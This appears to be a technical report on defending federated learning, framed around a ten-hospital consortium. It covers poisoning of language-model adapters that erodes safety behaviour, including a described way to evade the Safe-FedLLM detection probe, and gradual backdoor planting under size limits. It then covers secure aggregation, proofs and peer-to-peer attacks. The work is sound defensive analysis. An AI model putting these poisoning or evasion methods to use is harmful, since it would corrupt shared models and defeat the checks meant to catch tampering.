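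Servers usually check and average $A$ and $B$ separately, and *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) shows that attackers can exploit this. For example, if each matrix is a single number, four honest participants might send the pairs (0.25, 2), (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.25). Every product is 0.5. An attacker who sends (2, 2) stays within the honest range for both numbers, but the product is 4, eight times the honest value. The server could also check the products, but most systems avoid the extra work.

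Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tested a federation the size of the hospitals', with ten participants. The server picked three of them at random in each of 100 rounds. Malicious participants trained on harmful answers, a form of data poisoning. With plain averaging and two malicious participants, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to harmful requests that passed a pattern-based safety check fell from 91% to 61%. The share that passed a stricter check by another language model fell from 76% to 21%. The model's score for ordinary conversation did not fall, so a test of general quality would have missed the attack.

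This is compatible with the 2021 finding about organisations, which concerned overall accuracy. A participant needs to do much less to change one kind of model behaviour than to lower the model's overall accuracy.

Safe-FedLLM tries to recognise harmful updates with a probe, a simple classifier that outputs the probability that an update is malicious. Tao and colleagues trained it beforehand on updates labelled harmless or harmful. The probe uses only the change in the $B$ matrices of the model's first layer.

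In the most effective version, each participant trains a second, "shadow" adapter that is used only for detection and never enters the shared model. The probe checks this adapter after every training step. If it flags a share $\rho$ of the steps, the participant's weight in the average is multiplied by $(1-\rho)^7$. Flags on 10% of steps cut the weight to 48% of its original value, and flags on 30% cut it to 8%. If most participants in a round look malicious, the server skips the round.

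The safety scores with three malicious participants out of ten were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging, no attackers | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| Plain averaging | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several of Krum's choices) | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 60.0% | 80.6% |
| Safe-FedLLM with shadow adapters | 91.9% | 97.9% |

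Tao and colleagues blame the failure of the older rules on the structure of adapter updates. Their test also put those rules at a disadvantage, because three of the ten participants were malicious and only three were picked per round. Attackers therefore form a majority in 18% of rounds, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can work in those rounds. The hospitals would avoid this problem by having all ten take part in every round.

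The attackers did not know about the defence or try to evade it, and the probe had already been trained on the same kinds of harmful data that they used. Each participant runs its own shadow adapter, so an attacker who knew the method could evade it by training the shadow on harmless data and the real adapter on harmful data. The server would have to prevent this, for example by requiring every participant to use attested hardware.

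The probe also works only for the model it was built for, and only if every participant starts from the same random adapter. Training took 3% longer, but the shadow adapter doubled the graphics memory needed.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) does not need examples of attacks. It applies when participants train a whole language model from scratch, rather than adapters. The server looks only at each participant's changes to the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, and keeps the latest set of changes from everyone as a reference. In each round, the server tests whether the participants fall into one group or two. If there are two, it discards the group further from the reference.

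In the tests, 200 participants trained small models, with 20 taking part in each round and up to 40% malicious. The malicious participants replaced every word their model should have predicted with a random one. The tests measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. As the share of attackers went from zero to 40%, the perplexity of a GPT-style model rose by 3% with this method, 28% with plain averaging, 17% with Multi-Krum and 15% with the best of the other methods.

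These models were still weak. With a perplexity of about 1,280, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,280 equally likely words. Random replacement is also a crude attack. Li and colleagues assume that attackers do not imitate honest normalisation changes, so they too leave open what happens when the attacker knows the defence. The method also assumes that participants keep the same identity throughout and that fewer than half are malicious. A contract between ten hospitals can ensure that identities stay fixed, but it cannot ensure that most of the hospitals are honest.

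### What to log and test, and how to undo the damage

Since no rule stops every attack, the hospitals also need ways to notice when something is wrong. The first is to test every new model separately at each hospital, because an overall average could hide a failure that affects only the specialist's patients. Each hospital sets aside, say, 200 labelled scans that it never trains on, and reports the model's accuracy on them after every round.

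Small test sets reliably reveal only large drops in accuracy. At 90% accuracy, 200 scans give a standard error of about two percentage points, so a single round can reliably detect only drops of about five points or more. Pooling all 2,000 scans reduces the standard error to 0.7 points but hides differences between hospitals. The hospitals should therefore report both individual and pooled accuracy, plus separate results for each important diagnosis.

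Slow poisoning is harder to notice because accuracy still improves, just less than it should. Each hospital can compare the shared model with one trained only on its own scans. If the shared model is no better, the cause may be poisoning or differences between the hospitals' data. To check a suspected participant, the hospitals can train for a few rounds with and without it and compare the results. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe a defence that checks single updates in a similar way. It combines the updates with and without each one, tests both models on separate data, and discards the updates that do the most harm. This requires an extra model test for every participant in every round.

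If the coordinator can see individual updates, it should log the following for each hospital and round:

- the length of the update, and how closely its direction matched the average
- whether the rule clipped or rejected it
- the running sum of its differences from the average

A running sum of each hospital's deviations exposes small shifts repeated in the same direction. Suppose a hospital's updates normally vary by one standard deviation from round to round, and an attacker shifts them by 0.25. After 144 rounds, the shifts add up to 36 standard deviations, while random variation adds up to about 12. Looking at many parameters together would reveal the attack much sooner. An honest specialist hospital's sum would also grow, so a high value should lead to a review of the hospital's data rather than automatic expulsion.

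Under secure aggregation, the coordinator cannot log individual updates because it never sees them. Each hospital should therefore keep an encrypted copy of its updates, which an agreed investigator can open later. If the hospitals publish commitments to their updates, the investigator can check that the copies are genuine.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors, so testers can add likely triggers, such as small marks, borders or text labels, to healthy and diseased scans and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can also have a program search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give the same diagnosis for nearly every scan. If the pattern for "healthy" is much smaller than the pattern for any other diagnosis, the model may contain a backdoor. The search can miss triggers that are not small patterns, such as the appearance of images from an unusual scanner. The hospitals should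 therefore first plant different kinds of backdoors in a trial model to find out which ones their search detects. These tests also apply to backdoors planted by the server.

Before the real training starts, the hospitals should also use made-up or public data to rehearse an attack, first with one dishonest member and then with two, who know the aggregation rule and try to evade it. A run without attackers is just as important, because it shows how much the rule disadvantages the specialist.

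If the hospitals discover poisoning, they can go back to an earlier model, but only if they have kept the model and the list of participants from every round. Suppose they discover in round 80 that one member's updates turned harmful in round 30. They return to the model from round 29 and repeat 51 rounds without that member. Expelling the member and continuing from the current model may not be enough, because a backdoor can survive many rounds of honest training.

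Repeating round 30 without the suspect can expose the suspect's update, just as repeating a round after a crash can. Adding noise in every round limits this leak, but the repeated rounds also count against the privacy budget. The contract should therefore specify who can order a rollback and how much of the budget to reserve for one. It should also require every hospital to withdraw the poisoned model from clinical use while the repeated rounds run.

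## Checking updates that nobody is allowed to read

Rules that limit a dishonest hospital's influence work by examining individual updates, but secure aggregation hides those updates from the coordinator. Suppose nine hospitals compute an update of 1.0 for some parameter, the tenth chooses −50, and all ten mask their values before sending them. The average is −4.1, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The coordinator can see that something is wrong, but it cannot tell which hospital is responsible because every masked value looks random.

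The company could look for the culprit by recomputing the sum without one hospital at a time, but, as with a round repeated after a crash, comparing the sums would expose everyone's updates. If it discards the round instead, the culprit can send a bad update every time and stop training altogether. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues that a protocol must remove bad updates, not just detect them. A bad update can also go unnoticed. If the tenth hospital sent −2, the average would be 0.7 and nobody would suspect anything.

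A hospital can also ruin the sum by adding a mask that doesn't match the one its partner subtracts. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that the standard masking protocol protects privacy but does not guarantee a correct sum when participants cheat.

### Proving that an update is small

A size limit applies to each update separately, so a hospital can prove in zero knowledge that its update is within the limit. It cannot do this for Krum or the median, which also depend on other hospitals' updates that it never sees. Ideally, a hospital would prove that it trained honestly, but according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), such a proof involves billions of arithmetic constraints per iteration.

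Suppose the limit allows values from 0 to 15, with negative values shifted into that range. A hospital with a value of 13 writes it in binary as 8 + 4 + 0 + 1, commits to each digit, and proves that each digit $d$ satisfies $d(d-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1. Anyone can then combine the four commitments, weighted by 8, 4, 2 and 1, and check that they match the commitment to the value. The number 50 needs six binary digits, so no valid proof exists for it.

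To limit the length of a whole update, the hospital proves that the sum of the update's squared parameters is small. It must also prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wraps around at 100, the squares in the update (10, 1) add up to 101, which becomes 1, so the update looks tiny.

RoFL uses one commitment per parameter. For 262,000 parameters, a strong machine needs 154 seconds to make the proofs and a weaker one 477 seconds. Each participant uploads 51 MB, 48 times as much as without protection. To shorten this process, the server can check a random subset of parameters, chosen after the participant has committed to all of them. If an attack must push at least 0.5% of the parameters over the limit, about 3,700 checks miss it only once in 100 million attempts. Sampling cuts the strong machine's proof time from 154 seconds to 9. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón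 and colleagues (2023) consider sampling insufficient because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing a few parameters by a large amount.

ACORN proves the limit for every parameter but commits to the whole update with a single 32-byte value. Bell and colleagues compared the traffic for 1,000 participants and 262,000 parameters, with up to 5% of participants dishonest and 5% absent:

| Protocol | Traffic per participant | If a participant cheats |
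|---|---:|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB | Nobody checks |
| Secure aggregation, no size check | 1.0 MB | Nobody checks |
| RoFL | Over 51 MB | The round can fail |
| EIFFeL (extrapolated) | 240 GB | The protocol removes the bad update |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | The round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | The protocol removes the bad update |

ACORN-detect takes a laptop up to 80 seconds for 250,000 parameters. If time and traffic grow in proportion to the number of parameters, the hospitals' model of 11 million parameters would need about an hour per round and 43 MB of traffic per hospital. That is slow but feasible for a model that trains over several days.

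ACORN-robust finds cheats by making each pair of participants commit to their shared mask. A mismatch exposes the cheat if the other member of the pair is honest. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) calculated in *Armadillo* that this search typically takes 9 to 13 exchanges with the server. Their own protocol needs three. In simulations with 1,000 participants, it finished in 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 for ACORN-robust. But it relies on a committee of more than 255 members, so ten hospitals cannot use it as designed.

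Both protocols assume an honest-but-curious server. RoFL and ACORN-detect are meant to preserve privacy against a malicious one, but Ma and colleagues argue that the usual proof of this fails once participants also prove facts about their inputs.

In EIFFeL, the participants check one another's updates. Each participant splits its update and a proof into pieces and sends them to the others, who verify the proof together without seeing the update. The check can be any test of a single update that can be written as arithmetic, such as its similarity to the previous round's result. With 100 participants, ten of them dishonest, a participant needed 11 seconds and 132 MB for only 10,000 parameters.

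EIFFeL's computation and communication grow with the number of participants times the number of dishonest ones it allows for, so it suits ten hospitals better than a thousand phones. With ten hospitals, two of them dishonest, 11 million parameters would take roughly five minutes and 3 to 4 GB per hospital. EIFFeL's weakness is privacy, because it sets the secret-sharing threshold one above the number of dishonest participants it allows for. Any three colluding hospitals could therefore rebuild another's update, whereas masks with a threshold of eight withstand five colluding hospitals.

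### Several servers run the rule together

If two or more servers hold secret shares of each update, they can check it jointly. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) does this to enforce a limit on the update's norm. For updates with many values, its method adds a few percent to the traffic, whereas earlier methods multiplied it by 16 to 32. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees validate the secret-shared gradients before adding them up.

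Other robust rules require sorting, which is expensive on hidden data. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that a comparison must take the same number of steps whatever the values, or its running time would reveal something about them. *PRoVeFL*, published in July 2026, avoids most of this cost by decrypting disguised intermediate results and comparing those:

1. The servers create a joint encryption key, which they can use to decrypt only if all of them cooperate. They also create a random multiplier $r$ that no single server knows.
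2. Each participant cuts its update into slices, one per server. It encrypts each slice multiplied by $r$ and publishes a commitment to every parameter.
3. Each server calculates what the rule needs for its slice, such as the differences between participants' values, while the data stay encrypted.
4. The servers decrypt these results together, check one another's work against the commitments, and stop the round if a check fails.
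5. The servers sort, filter or score the disguised results in the clear.

For updates of 5, 7 and 9 and a multiplier of 40, the decrypted differences are −80, −80 and −160. Their signs give the order of the updates, which is all the trimmed mean needs. The design also supports Krum and FLTrust. It allows any number of malicious participants as long as one server is honest, though each robust rule still has its own limit on how many bad updates it can handle.

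The speed is impressive. For a simple limit on each parameter, with 200 participants, 500,000 parameters and two servers, PRoVeFL compares as follows with two earlier multi-server systems:

| System | Time per participant | Sent per participant | Time per server | Sent per server |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prio | 78 s | 262 MB | 458 s | 0.01 MB |
| ELSA | 38 s | 258 MB | 31 s | 12,800 MB |
| PRoVeFL | 0.7 s | 20 MB | 3.5 s | 10 MB |

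The largest model had 818,000 parameters and took 1.1 seconds, against 18 for ELSA and 4,742 for RoFL. More complex rules need more traffic. With 100,000 parameters and two servers, the totals were:

| Rule | 10 participants | 200 participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limit on length | 5 MB | 5 MB |
| FLTrust | 26 MB | 527 MB |
| Trimmed mean | 61 MB | 5.9 GB |
| Krum | 110 MB | 26 GB |

Krum compares every pair of participants, so ten hospitals require 45 comparisons and 200 participants require 19,900. If traffic grew in proportion to model size, Krum would need about 12 GB per round for the ten hospitals at 11 million parameters. In tests on small photographs, all three rules kept accuracy near 90%, with a small drop when 40% of participants were malicious.

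The method is fast, but its privacy protection looks much weaker. It multiplies every parameter by the same number, so the servers learn the ratios between values. Under FLTrust, the servers know their own trusted update and can divide it out, which leaves each hospital's update times one unknown constant. That constant cancels in the attack that divides a weight gradient by a bias gradient, so the servers could still recover patient records.

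PRoVeFL adds a small random number to each disguised value to stop a colluding hospital and server from working out $r$. But this number must be small enough to preserve the order of the values, so the hospital and server could still estimate $r$ closely. The published privacy proof treats the disguised values as uniformly random, which cannot be true of values that keep their order. The commitments are also plain powers, which give weak protection to 16-bit parameters.

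The hospitals should not replace their masks with PRoVeFL until cryptographers have repaired these problems. They would also need to know how long the checks take, which the evaluation doesn't show because it only counts operations. For Krum, it counts one check per parameter, but the protocol describes one for every pair of participants, which is 45 per parameter for ten hospitals. The protocol also needs every server to be running, so each extra server makes an outage more likely.

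### Comparing groups

A coordinator can also combine bucketing with secure aggregation. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021), the coordinator learns only the average of each random group and applies a robust rule to those averages. *CQSA* (2026) also aggregates in clusters. This approach adds almost no computation beyond the secure aggregation.

If the ten hospitals form groups of four, three and three, and one hospital in a group of three sends −50 while the rest send 1.0, the group averages are 1, 1 and −16. The median is 1, so the attack fails, but using the median also discards the updates of the two honest hospitals in the attacker's group. If groups are assigned at random, two attackers would land in different groups 73% of the time, which would let them control the median.

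Each hospital's update is now summed with only two or three others instead of nine, so two colluders can be enough to expose it. The 2021 design also regroups participants several times per round to reduce random variation, which gives the coordinator new sums of the same updates. With three groups, five different groupings would usually be enough to solve for all ten updates.

Phones are a better fit. With 1,000 phones in 20 groups of 50, one malicious phone spoils one of the 20 averages, and each honest phone's update is hidden among 49 others. The coordinator must choose the groups at random, since a malicious coordinator could otherwise group a victim with fake phones it controls.

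### Running the rule in a TEE

A TEE can decrypt the updates and apply any robust rule at close to normal speed. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a paper on federated learning in agriculture, uses TEEs because multi-party computation needs more computing power. Participants also do less work. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), each sets up one encrypted channel to the TEE, and its work does not grow with the number of participants.

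Memory can limit aggregation inside a TEE. At four bytes per parameter, ten updates of 11 million parameters take up 440 MB, but ten updates to a language model with 8 billion parameters take up 320 GB. *Emerging Paradigms for Securing Federated Learning Systems* (2025) describes a design that divides the aggregation among several TEEs. Training is harder to move into a TEE because most available TEEs run on ordinary processors, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out.

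The hospitals must then trust the hardware and its host. The conflict between hiding and inspecting also returns if they mask their updates as a second layer of protection, because the TEE can no longer compare them. Size proofs work on masked updates, so the hospitals could combine the two. For the hospitals' model, the options compare as follows:

| Method | What it can enforce | Added cost per round | What the hospitals must assume |
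|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN-detect | A size limit | About an hour per hospital, little traffic | No hospital keeps cheating to stop the rounds |
| EIFFeL | Any check on a single update | About five minutes and 3 to 4 GB per hospital | At most two hospitals are dishonest |
| PRoVeFL | Most robust rules | Untested at this size; about 12 GB of traffic for Krum | One server is honest, and someone repairs the privacy flaws |
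| Groups | A robust rule on group averages | Almost none | Groups are random, with at most one attacker |
| TEE | Any rule | Almost none | The hardware and its host are trustworthy |

### Why a size limit misses a small backdoor

Without a limit on the length of updates, an attacker can plant a backdoor in one round. Lycklama and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 30 participants per round, and one participant planted a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30. A length limit prevented this, even against three attacks that adapted to the limit.

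An attacker can stay within the limit by spreading a change over many rounds. In the earlier example, one of the ten hospitals raised a parameter by 2 by sending 20 once. Under a limit of 2, it can send 2 each round, which raises the parameter by 0.2 per round and reaches the same total in ten rounds, provided the honest hospitals' updates do not reverse the change. Their updates will do so only if their own data contain the cases the attacker is targeting.

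Lycklama and colleagues tested this with an attacker who took part in every round. The attacker made the model classify ordinary sevens as ones less than 10% of the time. For sevens written in the European style, which were rare in honest participants' data, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. Adding a small pixel pattern to ordinary images made them rare too, and the success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points. Attackers who only trained on mislabelled data did similarly well on such rare inputs. They compute their updates correctly from false data, so every size proof is valid.

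Lycklama and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker can take part continuously when the clients are phones, because the server picks a few at random from a huge pool. The ten hospitals take part in every round, so a compromised hospital would be a continuous attacker.

A limit that is too loose allows crude attacks, but one that is too tight slows training. Honest updates usually shrink as training progresses, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues instead had participants report the length of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median, a value that a minority of dishonest participants cannot move far. The hospitals should check in a trial run how often this limit would restrict the specialist centre, whose updates may be longer for good reasons.

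### What nobody has measured at scale

RoFL and PRoVeFL were tested on at most 818,000 parameters. Ma and colleagues tested about 16,000 and say large language models are out of scope. At ACORN's speed, a laptop would need about 30 days per round to produce a proof for 8 billion parameters. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) ties the proof to the encrypted update and needs no separate range proof for each parameter, which should help with scaling.

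LoRA adapters are a more realistic target. An adapter with 64 pairs of rank-8 matrices has about 4.2 million parameters and would take around 22 minutes at ACORN's speed. But harmful training data can produce adapter updates of ordinary length, so before relying on size proofs, organisations that fine-tune language models together should measure whether a limit that accepts honest members' updates also prevents the loss of safety seen in Safe-FedLLM's tests. Multi-server designs need testing across separate sites, because PRoVeFL's figures come from a single machine with 112 logical processors and exclude real network delays.

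## Training without a coordinator, peer to peer

In every design so far, one party or a small group of servers combines the updates of all the participants. In peer-to-peer training, also called decentralised federated learning, each participant sends its model to a few others, called its neighbours, and combines the models it receives with its own. The ten hospitals could then train without the company, and no single outage would stop them. But each hospital would receive other hospitals' models directly, and there would be no official copy of the shared model.

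### Gossip averaging

The usual method is gossip averaging. In each round, a participant trains its model on its own data, swaps models with its neighbours, and replaces its model with a weighted mean of its own and theirs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, write the averaging step as

$$w_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,w_j^{(t)}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that participant $i$ gives to participant $j$'s model. The weight is zero if the two are not neighbours.

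Suppose four participants form a ring and hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for one parameter. Each replaces its value with the average of its own value and its two neighbours' values. Participant 1 has participants 2 and 4 as neighbours, so its new value is (1 + 3 + 7)/3, or about 3.67.

| Participant | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.89 |
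| 3 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

The mean stays at 4 throughout because each participant's value enters three averages with a weight of one third. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squared distances from 4, falls from 4.47 to 1.49 to 0.50, a factor of three per step.

This works only if everyone follows the rule. If participant 1 ignored its neighbours and always sent 1, the other three would eventually end up at 1 too.

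In practice, the models never agree completely, because each round of local training pushes them apart again. Li and colleagues describe an alternative that makes agreement part of the training objective. They argue that it could work better when participants' data differ, but few researchers have tried it in federated learning.

### How the shape of the network sets the speed

On the ring of four, every pattern of disagreement shrinks to a third of its size per step. On a ring of ten, the pattern that shrinks most slowly has high values on one side of the ring and low values on the other, and it keeps 87% of its size per step. The spectral gap is the share that the slowest pattern loses per step, which is 13% for the ring of ten, and a larger gap means faster agreement.

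The table compares networks for the ten hospitals by the number of steps each needs to cut the differences between the hospitals' models a hundredfold, with no training between steps. Each hospital gives equal weight to its own model and each neighbour's.

| Network | Steps | Models sent in total | Lost links that can cut off a hospital | Parties that receive a hospital's model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
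| Central coordinator | 1 | 20 | 1 | The coordinator |
| Ring | 34 | 680 | 2 | 2 hospitals |
| Three well-chosen neighbours each | 7 | 210 | 3 | 3 hospitals |
| Four hubs in a ring, two per hospital | 5, among the hubs | 80 | 2 | 2 hubs |
| Fully connected | 1 | 90 | 9 | 9 hospitals |

Hospitals in a ring send only 20 models per step, as many as with a central coordinator, but they reach agreement slowly. If one link fails and the hospitals on either side give its weight to their own models, the ring becomes a chain and agreement takes 139 steps instead of 34. Training can tolerate some disagreement, so hospitals would normally run one or a few steps per round, but a chain would leave their models much further apart.

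With ten hospitals, connecting everyone is practical. For a model of 11 million parameters at four bytes each, a hospital would upload about 400 MB per round. With 1,000 participants, a fully connected network would send nearly a million models per step, while a ring would need about 350,000 steps to come close to agreement. Random links are a good compromise at that size. Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022) note in *Muffliato* that a random network agrees quickly if each pair is linked with a probability somewhat above $\ln(n)/n$, which for 1,000 participants means seven or more neighbours each on average.

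The hub design in the table is hierarchical. In *How to Learn Collaboratively*, Sharma, Zhao and colleagues propose that each participant send its model to at least two hubs. The hubs average the models they receive, gossip among themselves and send the results back. In a test with 64 participants, a network with five hubs and 133 links produced more accurate models than a peer-to-peer network with 150 random links.

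Participants can also save traffic by contacting only some of their neighbours. Milasheuski, Nicoli and Savazzi (2026), in *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested this on three networks. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Neighbours contacted each round | 8 participants | 32 participants | 77 participants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (each trains alone) | 40.7% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
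| Half, with the most similar data preferred | 56.1% | 45.8% | 39.0% |
| Half, at random | 57.3% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Half, chosen by position in the network | 57.7% | 50.1% | 40.3% |
| All | 62.0% | 54.5% | 43.2% |

Contacting a random half of the neighbours instead of all of them lowered performance by about three to six percentage points, and choosing neighbours by their position in the network recovered at most about one of those points. On the largest network, the gain over random choice reached three points when participants' data differed more strongly, but there was no gain on a network without clusters. Preferring neighbours with similar data was worse than choosing at random, probably because participants then learned less that was new to them.

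### What a peer can see and do

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) argue in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that removing the server weakens privacy, contrary to what many researchers have assumed, because every participant gains powers that only the server used to have. A curious participant can see each neighbour's model separately, instead of only the average of everyone's updates that it would get from a server.

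Those models reveal more than a shared one would, because each participant's model mostly reflects its own data and its neighbours' data until the network agrees. In a chain of five participants, the fifth one's model has a weight of only 1/54 by the time it reaches the first. Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell whether a given image was in a participant's training data. On sparse networks, a curious peer guessed better than a curious participant in server-based training, and the advantage disappeared only as the models converged.

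Adding links reduces this leak but creates another. Suppose a victim has two neighbours, an attacker and a third participant, who are also linked to each other. In the last exchange, the victim sent 5, the attacker 2 and the third participant 8. The attacker has seen all three values, so it knows that the victim starts the next round from their mean, 5. When the victim sends 5.4 after training, the attacker subtracts 5 to get the victim's update, 0.4. It can then try any of the reconstruction attacks that a curious coordinator could use.

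A malicious peer can even choose the victim's model. If the third participant now sends 8.1 and the attacker wants the victim to hold 1, the attacker waits for the others' models and sends 3 × 1 − 5.4 − 8.1 = −10.5. The victim's mean is then (5.4 + 8.1 − 10.5)/3 = 1. An attacker can use this method to install a crafted model that separates training records, or one with a backdoor. It doesn't have to send last, because calculating with the previous round's models works almost as well.

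Secure aggregation among neighbours would hide individual models, but two colluding participants can get around it. One obtains the sum of the models in a group that includes the victim, the other obtains the sum for the same group without the victim, and the difference is the victim's model. In a fully connected network, the second attacker can exclude the victim by pretending that it dropped out.

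Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no network shape protects participants from a curious peer better than server-based training does. A fully connected network with secure aggregation can match that protection, but every participant must do a server's work. Their experiments used small images spread evenly over the participants and a single training batch per round. Hospitals that train for many steps per round would leak less from each update, but the arithmetic of the attacks does not depend on the data.

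They name one exception, where participants can tell who is trustworthy and link only to those peers, so the attacker never becomes a neighbour. The question for the ten hospitals is therefore whether they trust one another more than they trust the company.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a defence with less overhead, in which each participant keeps its averaging weights secret so that nobody can work out its starting model. This is probably weak against a well-connected attacker. The averaged model has millions of parameters but only a handful of secret weights, so anyone who has seen all the models that went into the mean could estimate the weights closely.

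### When seeing only part of the traffic helps

Cyffers and Bellet (2020) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* that removing the server can improve privacy. They start from local differential privacy, in which each participant adds enough noise to protect itself from someone who sees everything it sends. In a peer-to-peer network, nobody sees everything, so less noise may be enough.

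In the simplest protocol, a running total travels around a ring of $n$ participants, and each adds its contribution. A participant sees only the total that arrives, which already mixes many contributions, so adding noise once every $n-1$ hops is enough. With ten participants, the result contains about a third of the noise that local differential privacy requires, the same amount a trusted server would need.

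The proof assumes that participants follow the protocol, that nobody can listen in on the links, and that neighbours do not collude. Suppose hospital 3 passes on a total of 20 and hospital 5 receives 27. If they share these totals, they can work out that hospital 4 contributed 7. Sending the total to a random participant each time, instead of along a fixed ring, lets the protocol tolerate a few colluders, but the gain is smaller.

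Cyffers and colleagues later extended the idea to gossip averaging. Each participant adds noise to its value once, and gossip then mixes the values and the noise. A participant leaks less to distant peers than to close ones, and gets no extra protection against its direct neighbours. Averaged over all participants, the privacy loss towards a given peer is $n/T$ times smaller than with local differential privacy, where $T$ is the number of messages that peer exchanges with its neighbours.

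Because of that ratio, the result means little for ten hospitals. On the ring, 34 steps with two neighbours give a $T$ of 68, far more than ten, so there is no gain. Even a single fully connected step gives a $T$ of nine. With 2,048 participants who have 11 well-chosen neighbours each, 26 steps give a $T$ of 286, and the average loss is about seven times smaller. *Muffliato* used 2,048 participants in its tests on artificial networks, and 2,000 and 4,000 in its tests that trained a model. Cyffers and colleagues also measured the loss on networks of Facebook friends, where members leaked very little to people outside their own circle.

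Cyffers and Bellet compare peer-to-peer training with a system in which an attacker sees every message, while Pasquini and colleagues compare it with a server that reveals only averages. The noisy protocols can approach the accuracy of a trusted server at the same level of privacy but do not beat it. They suit large networks in which members follow the protocol and mainly want protection from distant strangers. They do not protect against a neighbour who sends false models.

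According to Gabrielli and colleagues, the later paper *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) refines the privacy accounting to obtain tighter guarantees for the same noise, partly by letting participants share secrets that make some of their noise cancel. The benefit depends on real participants following the assumed communication pattern and keeping those secrets.

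### Robust averaging needs honest neighbours

A participant can replace the plain mean with a robust rule such as the median or clipping, but it can apply the rule only to the few models it receives. A rule that tolerates a minority of bad inputs fails for any participant whose neighbours are mostly malicious, even if malicious participants are rare overall. If 20% of 1,000 participants are malicious and each participant has six random neighbours, about 1.7% of the honest participants, or 14, will have at least four malicious neighbours. Sharma and colleagues point out that setting the rule's tolerance above the overall share of malicious participants does not prevent these failures.

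The honest participants must also stay connected to one another. If hospitals 1 and 6 on the ring of ten are malicious, the remaining eight form two chains of four. Even if the honest hospitals reject every bad model, the two chains never exchange anything, so they train separately.

Robust aggregation rules can also increase the privacy leak. In one version of centred clipping, each participant uses its own model as the reference point for clipping its peers' models. Pasquini and colleagues found that this limits the influence of malicious peers but gives the participant's own data more influence over its model, which then reveals more about that data.

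Peers hold labelled data, which gives them one advantage over a server. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that each participant use some of its own examples to test neighbours' models before averaging them. This would let a hospital notice a model that misreads its scans, but a small test set can give misleading results, and the hospital would still miss backdoors.

### Where the bad members sit

With a central server, it makes no difference which hospital an attacker compromises, as long as the data are similar. In a peer-to-peer network, the position matters. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measure how much weight honest participants give to bad ones over a whole training run:

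$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in B}\left(A^t\right)_{ik}$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest participants, $B$ the set of bad ones, and $(A^t)_{ik}$ the weight of $k$'s model in $i$'s after $t$ averaging steps.

For two bad hospitals on the ring of ten, the score after one round is 0.08 if they are next to each other and 0.17 if they are on opposite sides. After five rounds, the scores are 0.62 and 0.91. The score is lower for adjacent attackers because part of their influence falls on each other, so they reach fewer honest hospitals.

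The score can be calculated from the network and the number of rounds, without training a model. Gabrielli and Tolomei used it to place attackers in six kinds of network, to ruin accuracy and to plant backdoors. High-scoring placements consistently did severe damage, and they remained effective against robust aggregation rules even though the formula assumes plain averaging. Placement matters a lot for backdoors because their effect fades after a few hops.

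Most of the seven earlier papers that Gabrielli and Tolomei list placed attackers at random or at fixed positions, and one used the last participants in its numbering as the attackers. A defence tested this way can look strong because the attackers were poorly placed to do damage.

Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the attacker knows the whole network and that the network's links never change, which is realistic for ten hospitals with a published list of connections. Two attackers can occupy only 45 pairs of positions, so the hospitals can calculate the score for every pair and rehearse an attack from the worst ones.

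### Choosing neighbours by trust

Participants whose links change can also choose whom to learn from as they go. Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, tested this on 100 simulated mobile devices that learn to recognise physical activities from sensor data. Each device makes three checks before it averages in another's model:

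1. It estimates how reliably it can reach the other device.
2. It checks the other device's signed reports about who is linked to whom against its own observations and other devices' reports.
3. It runs the other device's model on its own data. If the model is uncertain because it has never seen such data, its weight falls. If the data are simply hard to classify, it keeps its weight.

A check in the second step catches some false neighbour lists. If device B has just delivered a message to device A, B's list must include A.

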